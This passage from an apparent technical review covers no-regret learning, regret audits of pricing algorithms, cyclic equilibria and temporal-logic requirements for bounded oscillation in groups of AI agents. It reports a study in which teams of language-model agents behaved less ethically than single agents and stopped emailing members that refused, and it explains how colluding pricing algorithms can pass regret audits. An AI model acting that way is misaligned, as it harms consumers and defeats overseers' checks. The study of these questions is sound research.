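In another example from Piliouras and colleagues, average behaviour is ideal but average cost is far from it. A large population of $N$ drivers chooses between two identical roads. The delay on each road is the number of its users raised to the power $p$. If $x$ is the share of drivers on the first road, multiplicative weights changes it to

$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a[x^p - (1-x)^p]}}, \qquad a \approx \varepsilon N^p,$$

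where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. An even split is both the equilibrium and the cheapest outcome. Near it, each step multiplies a small gap by $1 - ap/2^p$, so the equilibrium is stable if

$$a < \frac{2^{p+1}}{p}.$$

Above this threshold, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of two days, with most drivers on one road the first day and on the other road the next. For $p = 3$, the threshold is 5.33:

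| Effective step size $a$ | Share on the busier road | Average cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 6.04 | 90% | 5.2 |
| 6.87 | 95% | 6.5 |
| 9.47 | 99% | 7.7 |

In every row, each road carries exactly half the traffic on average. Delay is high because it rises faster than the number of users, so the extra delay on a crowded day outweighs the reduction on a quiet one. As $a$ increases, the ratio approaches $2^p$, which is 8 for $p = 3$ and 1,024 for $p = 10$.

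One reply is that the drivers should learn more slowly. With $a = 2^p/p$, small gaps close almost immediately. Piliouras and colleagues accept this but doubt that independent drivers could achieve it. For $p = 3$ and 1,000 drivers, $\varepsilon$ must be below about five billionths, and to choose it the drivers would need to know the size of the population and how delay depends on traffic. They also cite earlier work that found chaos among drivers who learn at different rates. The strength of this objection depends on who sets the learning rates. A company that runs all the routing agents could measure congestion and reduce the step size, while separate owners would have to agree on one.

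This example doesn't contradict Roughgarden's bound, because these drivers have a lot of regret. If the delay on a road carrying everyone is 1, then with 90% of drivers on the busier road, the average driver's delay is 0.66 a day, but it would have been only 0.37 if they had always taken the same road. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only with suitably small or shrinking steps. A tester would detect the problem by measuring regret, but not by measuring average traffic.

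### What an average leaves out

Even when we average the right quantity, two very different paths can have the same mean. Suppose two groups of agents dispatch ambulances:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 9 and 11 minutes on alternate days | 9 minutes on 99 days, 109 minutes on the 100th |
| Average over 100 days | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Worst day | 11 minutes | 109 minutes |

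Group B is faster than average on 99 days out of 100. But on the remaining day, a patient who can't survive a half-hour wait will die, and faster days afterwards can't make up for that. Judging a system by its average assumes that good periods can compensate for bad ones, which is false for deaths, bankruptcies and extinctions.

A disaster that happens only once has no effect on a long-run average. Its contribution after $T$ days is its size divided by $T$, which tends to zero however large the disaster was. The same is true of any fixed number of disasters, so a limit on the long-run average can't prevent them. The system needs a separate limit on its worst state.

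The bad phase may also hurt different people from those who benefit in the good phase. At every corner of the cycle that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, one player earns $M$, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing. The total is always close to its maximum, and the players take turns at earning nothing. But the pauses at the corners grow longer on every lap, so each player goes longer and longer without earning. A player who can survive only 100 rounds without earning will eventually fail, even though the group's average is the highest possible in the game.

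## Can each agent be held to a standard of its own?

Enforcing a limit on a group's average requires someone who is responsible for the whole group, and often no one is. Rival sellers, for example, each control one pricing algorithm, and none of them controls how the market as a whole behaves. A standard for a single agent avoids this problem because the agent's designer can meet it without anyone else's cooperation. A tester can also apply it to the agent's own record whether the group converges, cycles or behaves chaotically.

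### Three criteria for a learning agent

An early standard of this kind, which Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2002, still required the learner to settle on a fixed mixed strategy. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that this restricts how an agent plays and says nothing about what it earns. They proposed three criteria that concern only the agent's average payoff:

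- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a stated class, the agent earns nearly as much as the best response to that opponent would.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, it earns nearly its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in its worst Nash equilibrium. This ignores any equilibrium that another one improves on for one player without harming the other.

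"Nearly" means within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent must reach this level in a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the game.

The game of Chicken shows what the criteria require:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A player who always yields earns at least 1. No other strategy guarantees as much, because the opponent might always dare, so the security level is 1. For targeted optimality, suppose the stated class is opponents who dare with a fixed probability $d$. Daring then earns $4(1-d)$ on average and yielding earns $2-d$, so the agent should dare if $d$ is below 2/3. Against an opponent who dares half the time, the agent must average nearly 2.

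The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player always dares and the other always yields. In the third, each player dares two-thirds of the time and earns 4/3. No equilibrium is better than another for both players, so compatibility requires only the lowest equilibrium payoff, which is again 1.

Two players who take turns daring average a payoff of 2.5 each, which no pair of fixed mixed strategies can give both of them. Their play never settles, so it would fail a convergence test, but it easily passes the safety and compatibility tests.

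Compatibility requires more in the anti-coordination game. Always choosing different actions is an equilibrium that gives both players more than choosing at random, so compatibility requires that equilibrium's payoff of 1. The players using fictitious play who chose the same action as each other every round and earned nothing fail this test. They also fail the safety test, since either could have guaranteed itself 0.5 by choosing at random.

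Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm that meets all three criteria when the stated class is opponents with fixed strategies. It first tries the strategy that would earn the most if the opponent played its best response, which in Chicken means always daring. If this earns too little, it may switch to playing best responses to the opponent. It then checks whether the opponent's play looks fixed and chooses a longer-term strategy. Whenever its average falls too far, it returns to the strategy that guarantees the security level. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to $1/(\epsilon^3\delta)$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the rounds by eight.

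Most learning agents don't have fixed strategies, so against a different learner only the safety criterion applies, which in Chicken guarantees a payoff of only 1.

### Plausible non-collusion

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) developed a standard for sellers whose algorithms set prices. US courts generally look for an express agreement before holding firms liable for collusion, but pricing algorithms can reach high prices without communicating. Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Hartline and colleagues instead ask whether the seller responded well to the market it faced, which it can do however its rivals behave.

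In round $t$, the seller chooses a price $p_t$ from a list of $k$ prices. It would sell a quantity $x_t(p)$ between 0 and 1 at price $p$, given what its rivals charged, and each unit costs it $c$. Its calibrated regret is its swap regret over prices:

$$R_T(c) = \max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another. For example, it might substitute 0.50 every time the seller charged 0.60. A seller is plausibly non-collusive if $R_T(c)$ tends to zero for at least one cost $c$ in a range the regulator accepts as possible.

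This definition allows prices to move together. Hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each is then responding sensibly to the market.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate the definition with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys neither if both cost more than they are worth to the buyer. In equilibrium the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they charge 0.60 and 0.65, both earn more than in equilibrium, but the first seller isn't best responding. At 0.60 it sells to 34% of buyers and earns 0.169 a round, while at 0.50 it would sell to 44% and earn 0.175. Its calibrated regret therefore stays at about 0.006 as long as these prices last.

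### Auditing a seller from its prices

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) lists four requirements for such a rule. The rule should let sellers use information and optimise, depend only on the seller's own choices, be practical to compute, and work without access to source code. The audit therefore uses three records from each round: the probability the algorithm assigned to each price, the price it posted, and how much it sold.

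These records don't show what the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit estimates this by giving more weight to rarer prices. If $\pi_t(p)$ is the probability of posting $p$, the estimate is

$$\hat{x}_t(p) = \begin{cases} x_t(p)/\pi_t(p) & \text{if the seller posted } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a seller posts 0.50 one time in ten, each sale at that price counts as ten. Estimates from single rounds are very rough but correct on average. The auditor uses them to calculate regret for every permitted cost, takes the lowest result and adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret.

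The audit passes sellers with regret up to $r$, and fails those whose lowest regret over the permitted costs is $2r$ or more, each with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if the number of rounds is at least

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the highest price and $\underline{\pi}$ is the lowest probability that the seller gives to any price. With five prices up to 1, a target of 0.1, a lowest probability of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 4.2 million rounds. To detect the regret of 0.006 in the example, the target would have to be about 0.003, which raises the requirement to 4.6 billion rounds.

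Trying every price also costs the seller money. Giving each of five prices at least a 10% chance means choosing at random in half of all rounds. Lowering the minimum to 1% reduces the random choices to 5% of rounds, but with a target of 0.1 the audit then needs about 350 million rounds. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, but fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Even so, Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

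### Why ordinary regret is too weak

Ordinary regret compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned. Suppose the first seller in the example can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. This earns the first seller 0.178 a round. The best single price would earn 0.177, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes this difference.

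*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) showed that this failure can occur without private information. The paper studied algorithms that rarely choose a price if another would have earned much more in total so far. Many common no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, work this way. Because these rules respond to the whole history, they are slow to react when a rival changes its behaviour.

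In one market, a rival can lead any such algorithm to charge more than the equilibrium price in a fixed share of all rounds. The rival also charges more in those rounds, and both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, even though the ordinary regret of both tends to zero. This can't happen if the calibrated regret of both tends to zero, because the frequencies of their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium.

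### Untried prices and unknown costs

The 2024 audit works only if the seller gives every price a positive probability in every round. Some sellers have ordinary reasons not to do this. A shop might charge 2.99 but never 3.00, for example. The 2025 version drops this condition and uses pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. Since demand doesn't rise with price, the seller can't sell more at an untried price than at the nearest lower price it tried, and the audit assumes it would sell exactly that much. Below the lowest price tried, the audit assumes that everyone buys.

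Suppose the first seller tries only 0.50 and 0.60 while its rival charges 0.65. At 0.55, the audit assumes 44% of buyers would buy, when the true figure is 39%. At 0.95, it assumes 34%, when the true figure is 3%, so 0.95 appears to earn much more than either price the seller used. The seller will therefore fail the audit unless it sometimes tests very high and very low prices. The new method helps most with small gaps between prices. Hartline and colleagues proved that no audit can be more lenient about missing data and still reliably fail sellers whose regret doesn't vanish.

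A colluding seller can also pass if its prices would be reasonable for a firm with higher costs. In the example, cutting the price from 0.60 to 0.55 would win another 5% of buyers but lose 0.05 on each existing sale. The cut would be profitable only if the seller's cost were below about 0.21. If prices are set in steps of 0.05, 0.60 is the best choice for any cost between 0.21 and 0.31. The seller's true cost is 0.1, but if the regulator allows for costs up to 0.3, the price looks competitive.

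Learning algorithms can reach such prices without anyone lying about costs. Hartline and colleagues gave two Q-learners the correct costs and ran them 100 times, for a million rounds each time. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, so whether it passes a test with a threshold of 0.006 depends on which costs the regulator allows. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to narrow the range of allowed costs, or requiring companies that supply pricing software to record the costs that sellers enter.

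High prices can also persist if only one seller meets the standard. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where the first seller uses an algorithm with no swap regret, while the second picks prices at random with fixed probabilities and never reacts to its rival. If the second seller chooses those probabilities to earn a good profit, both sellers can profit from prices well above the competitive level. In numerical results, these prices were at least about 74% of the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit. But an auditor who checked only the first seller would pass it, even though buyers were paying well above the competitive level.

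A regulator with more access could test the strategies themselves. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) queries finished pricing strategies and maps how each combination of prices leads to the next. The method looks for patterns associated with rewards and punishments, so it may miss high prices that involve no threats. It also works on finished strategies, while the price audit can follow an algorithm that is still learning.

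### Cycles that no agent would leave

An agent can also meet a strict standard while play cycles forever. When two players take turns daring in Chicken, each makes the best response to the other's current move, so neither has any swap regret. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) extended this idea to games in which actions affect both the payoffs and the next state.

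In their main example, we can picture two players passing a token. Whoever holds it either keeps it or sends it to the other:

| Holder and action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

A payoff in the next round is worth three-quarters as much as the same payoff now. If player 1 always sends the token, player 2 prefers to send it back. Player 1 then prefers to keep it. That makes player 2 prefer to keep it too, and player 1 then prefers to send it again. So no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium with unchanging strategies, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

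But the players can also follow a timetable that repeats every five rounds:

| Stage | Player 1, if holding | Player 2, if holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

This is a cyclic equilibrium because at every stage and in every state, neither player gains by changing its own action. To check this, we calculate the value of each choice, assuming both players follow the timetable afterwards. For example, if player 1 holds the token at stage 4, sending is worth 6.82 and keeping 5.57. The closest comparison is at stage 1, where keeping is worth 5.19 to player 1 and sending 5.13. Ten comparisons cover the whole cycle, however long the game lasts. Once play reaches its regular pattern, player 1 averages 1.8 a round and player 2 averages 1.2, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 at the random equilibrium.

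Zinkevich and colleagues found such cycles with value iteration, which starts from an imagined final round and works backwards one round at a time. In games like this one, the method finds a cyclic equilibrium but never converges to the random one. They also tested it on thousands of random games in which players take turns, and it converged to a cycle of 100 stages or fewer in 99.99% of them (a one-stage cycle is an ordinary equilibrium). In random games where both players move at once, one version of the method found cyclic equilibria about 99% of the time.

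Sato and colleagues argued that an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit a regular cycle, but in a cyclic equilibrium, even a player who predicts the cycle can't gain by deviating from it. Requiring a cyclic equilibrium is therefore much stricter than requiring behaviour that repeats. The players in Shapley's game fail this standard under fictitious play, because each could earn more by switching actions earlier. Players also need a shared clock to follow a cyclic equilibrium. Value iteration calculates the timetable from known payoffs, but independent learners might never find it.

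### When every member passes

All these standards compare an agent's payoff with what it could have earned, so they don't count harm to anyone else. A group can also cause harm that can't be seen in any single action. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language-model agents draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals can leave less for everyone later.

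Testing each agent for ethical behaviour doesn't ensure that a team of agents will behave ethically. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single models and to teams built from the same model. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the single model on business goals but worse on ethics, scoring 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale, or 2.27 points lower when the researchers excluded refusals. When some agents in a team acceptably refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on with the project. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that no such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

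Harm can also come from how agents act together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits of one bidder at a time, including regret audits, can miss this kind of harm.

Good conduct by each member also doesn't limit how far the group swings. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) models a bank that borrows less when markets become volatile, a sensible precaution for any bank on its own. In calm years the bank's estimate of risk falls, so it borrows more and buys more assets, which pushes prices up. When prices slip, the estimate rises and the bank has to sell. Its sales push prices down further, which forces it to sell more. With roughly realistic settings, the model produces a slow boom followed by a crash every 10 to 15 years, even though the bank follows its rule throughout.

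Aymanns and colleagues found that the same rule works best when the bank is small, its borrowing is low and outside shocks are large. If the bank is large or borrows heavily, a nearly constant ratio of assets to equity is safer. A supervisor therefore can't tell from the bank's own accounts whether the rule is safe, because that also depends on how large the bank is relative to the rest of the market.

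## How should a requirement of bounded oscillation be written?

A supervisor of a group of learning agents has to decide what to require of the group. Some researchers try to remove oscillation, some try to limit it, and others accept it as informative or useful.

### Remove, limit or accept

Removing oscillation means choosing the game or the learning rule so that the agents come to rest. Gradient penalties do this for small GANs, and optimistic learning for many zero-sum games. A system at rest is easy to check, because the supervisor has only one state to inspect, and easy for other people to plan around. But the designer needs control over the agents' learning rules or payoffs, and no known practical learning rule works in every game.

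*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts that cycles "need not carry any risk" in themselves, but warns that they can defeat a system's purpose, as in the auctions with automated bidders. It suggests that regulators could require systems to pause, or return to earlier strategies, when their behaviour crosses a threshold. Stock markets offer a precedent. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms worsened a crash in which the US market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading halted temporarily. Such a rule requires someone to decide the threshold beforehand.

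Mahadevaiah (2026) argues in *Instability as insight* that researchers should accept persistent cycles and study them instead of dismissing them as noise, because agents with limited information and computing power will naturally keep adjusting. The article, published in the Journal of High School Science, divides each simulated run into ten periods and measures how each differs from the one before. If the measures stay flat, the agents are repeating the same kind of cycle, and if they trend in one direction, the agents are still reorganising. These measures help describe a cycle, but they don't show a supervisor whether it is acceptable. A more practical reason to accept some cycles is that they often shortened drivers' journeys in the routing simulation.

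One supervisor can hold different aims for different quantities. A city might accept that drivers keep changing routes while limiting the longest journey.

### Alignment as a continuing process

In AI research, alignment usually means making an AI system act as people intend. Several recent papers treat it as something a group of agents must maintain while its members interact and change. These papers differ in how much they specify that a tester could check.

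Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, call alignment "a dynamic and social process". In their example, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to organise medical aid together after an earthquake. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, while each government wants its own citizens to come first. They define an agent as aligned if its goals fit with those of other agents well enough to complete the task, without upsetting the balance between users' values or harming humanity's well-being. They don't say how to measure that balance or how far it may shift, and they call for new benchmarks and simulations. A checkable rule for the earthquake would have to be more like "no district waits more than 48 hours for supplies".

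*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) gets closer by borrowing from control theory, which engineers use to keep aircraft and power stations within their limits. It divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to society, with interactions between agents in the ninth. Each layer would give the next a guarantee, such as a region that contains every state the system can reach. This kind of guarantee suits a group that never settles because it doesn't require equilibrium. *Out of Control* is a position paper, however, and illustrates the idea with toy models.

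*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives definitions that a tester can apply. In its model, AI agents grow barley or hops, trade to make beer, and choose how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Agents that send less to humans expand faster, so evolution selects against sharing.

Under Chassang's definition, a population has evolutionarily stable alignment if humans receive some beer and the replicator dynamic returns the population to its original mix after a small invasion by any other type of agent. This definition is precise, but it requires a rest point. A population whose sharing cycled between 40% and 60% forever would therefore fail, although humans would always receive plenty, while one that came to rest sharing one part in a million could pass.

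Chassang's other measure is the proportion of time that a finite population spends in the aligned state when mutations keep occurring. It gives a very different verdict on "norm enforcers", agents that share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who has weaker principles. Norm enforcers pass the test for stable alignment. But if a population of $N$ agents contains only norm enforcers and selfish agents, and mutations are very rare, the long-run share of norm enforcers is

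$$\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of beer they give away. With ten agents and $s = 1/2$, this is about 0.2%. "Pragmatic" enforcers share and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority. Under certain conditions on their thresholds, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half its time in the aligned state.

A share of time is an average, so it doesn't limit how long a single bad spell can last. As mutations become rarer, good and bad spells both get longer, even if the share of time spent in each stays the same.

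Chassang also ran the game with language-model agents that revised their own written principles after every round. Over 100 rounds, humans received 33% of the beer when the population started as pragmatic enforcers, 27% when it started as norm enforcers and 14% when it started as simple altruists. Sharing declined over time in every case.

### The parts of a requirement

The template below is a synthesis, not an established standard. It takes its time conditions from temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold, and its recovery condition from control theory. It adds clauses about starting states, disturbances and changes to the group, which are needed to address the problems described above and below.

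| Part | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | $q(x)$ | What matters about the state $x$, such as a price or the share of agents using an action |
| Permitted region | $S = \{x : \ell \le q(x) \le u\}$ | States between a floor $\ell$ and a ceiling $u$, which the group must never leave |
| Good region | $A$, inside $S$ | States to which the group must keep returning |
| Longest absence | $T$ | The most time the group may spend outside $A$ at a stretch |
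| Starting states | $X_0$ | Where the group may begin |
| Disturbances | $W$ | The size and frequency of the shocks it must withstand |
| Changes to the group | $K$, $h$ | The most agents allowed, and the least time between updates |

Two operators of temporal logic are enough to connect the regions. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}$ means "at some time within the next $T$ units". The core of the requirement is that for every start in $X_0$ and every pattern of disturbances in $W$,

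$$\mathbf{G}\,(x \in S)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,(x \in A).$$

This means that the group is always safe and that, whenever it is outside the good region, it returns within $T$. Both conditions are needed, because the first alone would let the group stay at the edge of the permitted region forever, and the second alone would allow any excursion, however extreme, as long as it was short.

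Brief visits to the good region are enough to satisfy this formula. If the group has to stay there for a while, the formula needs another "always" inside it. The formula $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,d]}\,(x \in A)$ requires a visit of length $d$ to begin within every period of length $T$. Smith and Leahy (2026) set a similar requirement for robots in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, where a robot with a camera must spend at least 3 time units in a blue area every 10 time steps, for 100 steps.

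Some groups start outside the permitted region or leave it after a shock. For these, control theory has a condition called ultimate boundedness. Let $r$ be a reference point, which need not be a rest point, and let $b$ be a fixed distance. The system is ultimately bounded if for every starting distance $a$ there is a waiting time $T(a)$ such that

$$\|x(0)-r\| \le a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|x(t)-r\| \le b \;\text{ for all } t \ge T(a).$$

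A group that starts further away may take longer to arrive, but $b$ stays the same. Shares always lie between 0 and 1, so $b$ must be small enough to rule out some of the values they could take. Permanence, the ecologists' condition for coexistence, works the same way but sets a minimum for every share instead of a distance.

Suppose $B$ is the set of states within $b$ of the reference point. If the same deadline $T$ applies to all permitted starts, the requirement in temporal logic is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(x \in B)$. The order of the operators matters because $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}$ means that the group eventually enters $B$ and never leaves, while $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}$ means only that it keeps coming back.

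The disturbance clause must specify how often shocks may occur as well as how large they may be. In Chassang's model, norm enforcers repel any single invading type whose share is below $(1-s)/(2-s)$, which is one-third if they give away half their beer. But when mutations keep arriving, a rare run of them can push the invaders' share above this threshold, and the selfish type then takes over.

Changes to the group also need rules of their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that adding agents, or changing how much they explore, can abruptly alter how the whole system behaves. It suggests limits on the number of agents and on the size and frequency of updates. Three details are easy to miss when writing such limits:

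- A floor restricts how many types can exist. If every type must keep at least 15% of the population, there can be at most six.
- A new type starts below any floor, so the requirement must either exempt newcomers for a stated time or make them enter in large numbers.
- If every update restarts the clock for returning to the good region, a developer who updates the agents often enough never has to bring them back. The minimum gap $h$ between updates therefore has to be longer than $T$.

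### Measuring the margin

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the group came to failing. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities measured over time, also gives a score, called the robustness. Smith and Leahy set out the rules:

- For "$q$ is at least $\ell$", the score is $q - \ell$.
- For "this and that", it is the smaller of the two scores.
- For "always", it is the lowest score at any time in the period.
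- For "eventually", it is the highest.

To score a nested formula, we apply these rules from the inside out. The score for "always back above $g$ within $T$" is

$$\rho = \min_{t}\;\max_{0 \le \tau \le T}\;\big[q(t+\tau) - g\big].$$

For each moment, the inner part finds the best value in the next $T$ units of time, and the outer part takes the worst of these results. According to *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a record satisfies the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A score of exactly zero does not show whether the record satisfies the requirement.

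The score is in the units of the measured quantity, so if a requirement combines prices and waiting times, its author has to put the two scores on a common scale before taking the smaller. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) instead uses a margin measured in time, which is often easier to interpret for deadlines.

A tester also needs a record that extends past the period being checked. Checking that the group is back within 10 units from any moment in a 100-unit period requires a record of 110 units, because the deadline for the last moment falls 10 units after the period ends.

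### Three tests of one cycle

Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamic shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose a population starts with half its members playing rock and a quarter playing each of the other actions. The product of the three shares stays at 1/32. A share is at its highest or lowest when the other two are equal, so its extreme values satisfy

$$x\left(\frac{1-x}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{32}.$$

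The solutions between 0 and 1 are $1/2$ and $(3-\sqrt{5})/4 \approx 0.191$. Every share therefore swings between about 0.19 and 0.50. Integrating the equations gives a lap of about 11.3 units of time, during which each share spends about 5.1 units below 30%.

Here are three made-up requirements for this population:

| Name | In words | Formula | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Every share is always between 15% and 55% | $\mathbf{G}\bigwedge_i (0.15 \le x_i \le 0.55)$ | +0.041 | Met |
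| Turns | Each share is always back to at least 30% within 6 units | $\bigwedge_i \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,6]}\,(x_i \ge 0.3)$ | +0.036 | Met |
| Balance | The population is always back within 6 units to a state where all shares are at least 30% | $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,6]}\bigwedge_i (x_i \ge 0.3)$ | −0.050 | Failed |

The margin for Limits is the distance from the lowest share, 0.191, to the floor. For Turns, the worst case is a 6-unit period centred on a share's lowest point. By the end of that period the share has climbed to about 0.336, which is 0.036 above the target. The margin in time is about 0.9 units.

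Turns and Balance use the same numbers and differ only in whether the three shares may recover at different times. In this cycle the shares must recover at different times, because if all three were at least 0.3 at once, their product would be at least 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036, which is more than 1/32. The smallest share never rises above 0.25, so Balance fails by 0.05 and would still fail with a deadline of a thousand units. Yet all three shares are a third both at the equilibrium and in the long-run average, so a tester who checked either one would approve the system.

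The right wording depends on the purpose. Turns is enough if each type only needs a regular chance to recover, as with sellers who can live off savings between good periods. Balance is necessary if a task needs all three types at the same time.

The requirement Limits holds for every start at which the product of the shares is at least 0.028, which gives a precise set $X_0$. It can fail under repeated shocks. Suppose that whenever one type peaks, a shock can add two percentage points to its share and take one from each of the others. The first shock raises the peak from 50% to 52%. The dynamic doesn't pull the population back, so the next two shocks raise the peak to 54% and then 56%, which breaks the ceiling. For the same reason, the system is not ultimately bounded in any useful sense.

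If the payoff is 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, the population spirals inwards between shocks. It recovers from the first shock within one unit of time, so it can withstand any number of shocks if they are far enough apart.

### Requirements about the swings

A supervisor may care more about whether a quantity's swings are growing than about its value. This is hard to express in ordinary signal temporal logic, which compares a signal with fixed numbers rather than with its own earlier values. While studying biological rhythms, Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek (2012), in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics*, could describe a particular damped oscillation by listing its peaks and troughs, but could not describe damped oscillation in general.

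Their solution is a "freeze" operator, written $*$, which stores the current value as $x^*$ for later comparison. They express damped oscillation as

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\Big(\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}*\big[\mathbf{G}_{[1,10]}\,x^* \ge x + c\big]\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}*\big[\mathbf{G}_{[1,10]}\,x^* \le x - c\big]\Big).$$

The first half requires that within any 10 time units there is a moment when the signal is at least $c$ higher than at any time from 1 to 10 units later, so successive peaks have to fall. The second half requires the troughs to rise. If $c$ is positive, no bounded signal can satisfy this forever, because the peaks can't keep falling by a fixed amount. To allow a lasting cycle, we can set $c$ to zero and make the time windows longer than one period, so that a steady cycle passes and a growing one fails.

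The extra power makes checking slower. According to *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (2024), an earlier method for calculating the margin repeated one step for every value that could be frozen, and the time each repetition took grew with the square of the record's length.

Another option is to limit the signal's range over a period of time, which avoids having to name a centre. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) scores a requirement of this kind by searching all 8-unit windows that start within 10 units of a given moment and choosing the one in which the signal varies least. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle above, a share can stay within a range of 0.23 for 8 units, although it swings by 0.31 over a full lap. A limit of 0.25 would therefore pass a cycle that exceeds it on every lap. To prevent this, the window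 has to be at least as long as the slowest cycle the supervisor expects.

### Why starting states must be named

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models a market in which the same rules can lead to lasting cooperation or to collapse. Companies choose whether to make safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose more from adopting an unsafe one. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for advice from a media outlet that investigates companies, or follow a free outlet that guesses. The investigating outlet is right 90% of the time in the runs below.

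When many users pay for good advice, safe companies do well. Users then find they can stop paying and adopt everything, which lets unsafe companies spread. That makes good advice worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started two runs with the same costs and benefits, and with users divided equally between their four strategies. When 50% of companies began as safe, the population oscillated with high cooperation. When 45% did, the market collapsed until every company was unsafe and no user adopted AI. The collapsed state is stable throughout the range of values the researchers consider realistic, so we can't determine whether this market meets a requirement that leaves out the starting state.

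They also tried 1,172,286 starting states under slightly different costs. The market collapsed from 38.6% of them, and the average rate of cooperation over all starts was 0.54. If the collapsed runs contributed almost nothing to that average, the others must have averaged about 0.88, so 0.54 describes neither outcome. The 38.6% is also not an estimate of how likely a real market is to collapse, because every starting mix was weighted equally and real markets don't start at random points on a grid. Their equations also contain a factor that the standard replicator dynamic doesn't have, so the exact percentage may differ under the standard version.

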